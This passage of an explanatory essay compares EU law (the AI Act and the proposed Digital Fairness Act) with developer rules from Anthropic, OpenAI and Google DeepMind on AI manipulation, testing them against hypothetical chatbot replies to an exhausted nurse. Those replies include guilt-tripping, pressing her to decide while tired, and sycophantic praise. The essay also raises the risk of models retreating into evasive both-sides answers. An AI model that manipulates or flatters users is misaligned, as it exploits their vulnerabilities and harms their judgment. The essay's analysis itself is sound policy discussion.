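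Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains two prohibitions that lawmakers have added to the AI Act. Both began to apply on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material. These bans are much easier to apply than a ban on manipulation, because an investigator can look at what the system produces without working out how it influenced anybody.

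### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it, and it would start to apply 12 months after entering into force.

The Digital Fairness Act's definition of vulnerability would fit temporary states better than the AI Act's does. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) quotes a test that includes any "circumstance of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from someone's circumstances and not only from belonging to a category. A night without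 sleep might be grave enough to qualify, but tiredness after an ordinary working day presumably would not.

Article 10 of the proposal would forbid traders from designing or operating online interfaces in ways likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers". Similar rules already apply to online platforms, but this one would apply to any trader with an online interface and doesn't mention significant harm. It is unclear whether a chatbot's sentences would count as part of the interface, as a button does.

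The larger limitation is that the Act would regulate commercial practices, and whether to report a friend isn't a consumer decision. However, Sibony and colleagues point out that the proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service is one. If a model praised the nurse and she came back the next night because she enjoyed it, the Act might cover the praise's effect on her return even if it didn't cover the effect on her moral decision. It could therefore apply to flattery more easily than to the remark that a good person would not hesitate, because that remark is unlikely to bring many users back.

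The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a general ban on personalised advertisements that exploit consumers' vulnerabilities, but the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the article on advertising doesn't include one. The omission matters for chatbots that carry advertising. The article restricts ads targeted at minors or based on sensitive data, such as health. It doesn't oblige companies to collect more data to find out who is a minor, which protects privacy but would also give them a reason not to check users' ages.

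In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at a digital rights organisation, thinks the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. In *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*, Peters (2026) gives the technology industry's objection that it duplicates laws already in force. The first criticism applies especially to tired people, who are the least likely to look for a setting that protects them.

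### Rules that developers give their models

Developers can regulate a single sentence that an AI writes, which a law aimed at significant harm can't. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 and uses in training Claude, says that Claude should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypassing their rational agency. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. The constitution treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. It also tells Claude not to flatter people or try to make them rely on it more than is good for them.

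This rule draws on most of the theories. Its reference to psychological weakness comes from the vulnerability account, and its reference to rational agency from the older view that manipulation bypasses reason. Its condition on emotional appeals resembles Noggle's ideals for emotion and attention. In its remark about disclosure, hidden influence is a warning sign of manipulation rather than its definition.

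The disclosure test has a weakness in this form because it depends on what the model is comfortable disclosing. A model that sincerely believed tired people should be hurried into doing the right thing might be willing to tell the nurse so. The test works better if the model also considers whether she would object if it told her. The ban on exploiting people's weaknesses covers this case even without that addition.

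Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good values and judgment to imposing strict rules, though it accepts firm rules where errors would do serious harm or where a lack of rules would encourage manipulation. Judgment suits this subject because the same description of a patient can inform one nurse and frighten another. But relying on judgment also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether Claude has broken the rule. Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the document, and the company's own measurements of sycophancy support this.

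A critic in Lawfare objects that the constitution reflects a particular culture because it treats the autonomous rational agent as the basic unit of moral concern. This may be true of the document as a whole, but it doesn't weaken the rule on manipulation much. A nurse who thinks of herself first as a member of a family or a ward can still object to an adviser who waits to advise her until she is exhausted.

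OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, its formal framework for how models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). The February 2025 version prohibited the model from pursuing its own agenda by steering users, whether through psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts or selective emphasis. This rule puts more weight on the influencer's purpose than Anthropic's does, so it is closer to Klenk's account. It would apply to the zealot who gives the nurse only sound reasons but chooses them all from one side. It fits flattery less well, because a model that endorses whatever the user already thinks is hardly pursuing its own agenda.

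The Model Spec deals with flattery separately. A passage quoted in *Enterprise Sycophancy* (2026) says that the assistant shouldn't say yes to everything "like a sycophant" and may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. The same version also says that the factual content of an answer shouldn't change with how a user phrases the question. That rule is easy to test, but it is less useful for disagreements about values, where the facts may stay the same while the emphasis shifts towards what the user wants to hear.

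Some rules against manipulation protect other people from the user. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists a rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views, which would stop a campaign from having the model write thousands of tailored messages. The rule would not protect a user who asked the model for moral advice for herself.

Since September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has included harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities for which the company tests its models. The concern is that someone could misuse a very persuasive model to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm on a large scale. The framework helps the company decide what precautions a model needs, and the company's experiments with manipulative cues serve a similar purpose. The framework doesn't set rules for how a model should talk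 to individual users, so a model could regularly guilt-trip people and still be far too weak a persuader to cause concern under it.

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein argues for a right not to be manipulated. He describes manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice, which is closer to the trickery account than his 2015 definition was. He bases the right partly on dignity and partly on welfare. The welfare argument is that people usually know more about their own lives than a manipulator does, so the decisions they are tricked into tend to be worse.

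A moral right is easier to defend than a legal one. In "Manipulation As Theft", Sunstein had already warned that a general legal ban on manipulation could be both too vague and too broad. The law doesn't forbid lies as such, or unkindness, and a ban on everything that fails to respect reflective choice might forbid much of ordinary life. He recommended starting with particular practices, above all theft-like ones that take people's money without their real consent. A subscription that is deliberately hard to cancel is an example.

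That approach would leave moral advice mostly outside the law, since a model that guilt-trips the nurse hasn't taken anything from her. One reason to accept this is that a vague law against exploiting emotion would give anyone who disliked a moral argument's conclusion a way to attack its method. People have long used vivid description, shame and appeals to what decent people do when arguing about morality. Abolitionists described whippings in detail because readers who knew about slavery in the abstract had not taken in what it was like.

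The effect could be stronger on AI companies than on human speakers, who usually care about what they want to say. A company facing a fine of 7% of its turnover has little to gain from letting its model give an opinion about a falsified safety record. The easiest way to comply would be to have the model list considerations on both sides and say nothing else, even when one side is plainly right. Users would then lose honest moral advice, and they might not be better protected, because a list can mislead by what it includes.

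On the other hand, companies already shape what their models say about ethics, and users can't see how. A speaker's freedom to argue also seems less important when the speaker is a product and the listener may not realise what it was trained to do. The best compromise is probably to prohibit narrow practices that have no place in honest argument, such as inventing a deadline or timing an appeal for when someone is tired, without restricting the strength or content of moral arguments. An adviser that avoided both practices could still tell the nurse, as forcefully as the facts allowed, that patients might be hurt.

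### The five replies under two rules

The table applies Article 5(1)(a) and Anthropic's rule to the replies. The article concerns systems that use such techniques, so a single reply would be evidence of a violation, not the violation itself.

| Reply | Article 5(1)(a) | Anthropic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets out reasons on both sides | Lawful persuasion | Allowed |
| 2. Asks her to imagine the patients | Lawful if the picture is representative; possibly deceptive if it isn't | Allowed if the picture is accurate and relevant |
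| 3. Presses her to decide tonight | Probably a manipulative technique if it relies on her exhaustion, but prohibited only if significant harm is likely | Not allowed if it relies on her exhaustion, even if every statement is true |
| 4. Says a good person would not hesitate | Possibly a manipulative technique, with the same condition about harm | Not allowed, because the guilt it appeals to doesn't fit the facts |
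| 5. Praises her and endorses her leaning | Hard to prohibit, because she may have decided the same way without it | Not allowed if the model would have praised either choice |

The two rules differ most over replies 3 and 4, mainly because of Article 5's harm requirement. If a model hurried the nurse into a report and the friend lost her job despite having an innocent explanation, there might be a case under Article 5, but there almost certainly wouldn't be if the nurse was right to report. The verdict is the same either way under Anthropic's rule, as it is under the vulnerability account.

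Neither rule would stop the model from urging her to act at once if a patient really were in danger that night.

Reply 5 is difficult for the law even when it does serious damage. Suppose the praise encourages the nurse to keep quiet and a patient is later hurt, which is significant harm to another person. Article 5(1)(a) also requires the technique to cause a decision that she would not otherwise have taken, and she was already leaning towards silence. A regulator would have to show that she would have changed her mind by morning without the praise, which nobody could prove for a single nurse. But if a chatbot has millions of users, researchers could compare people who received praise with people who received a frank answer, and see how many in each group had second thoughts.
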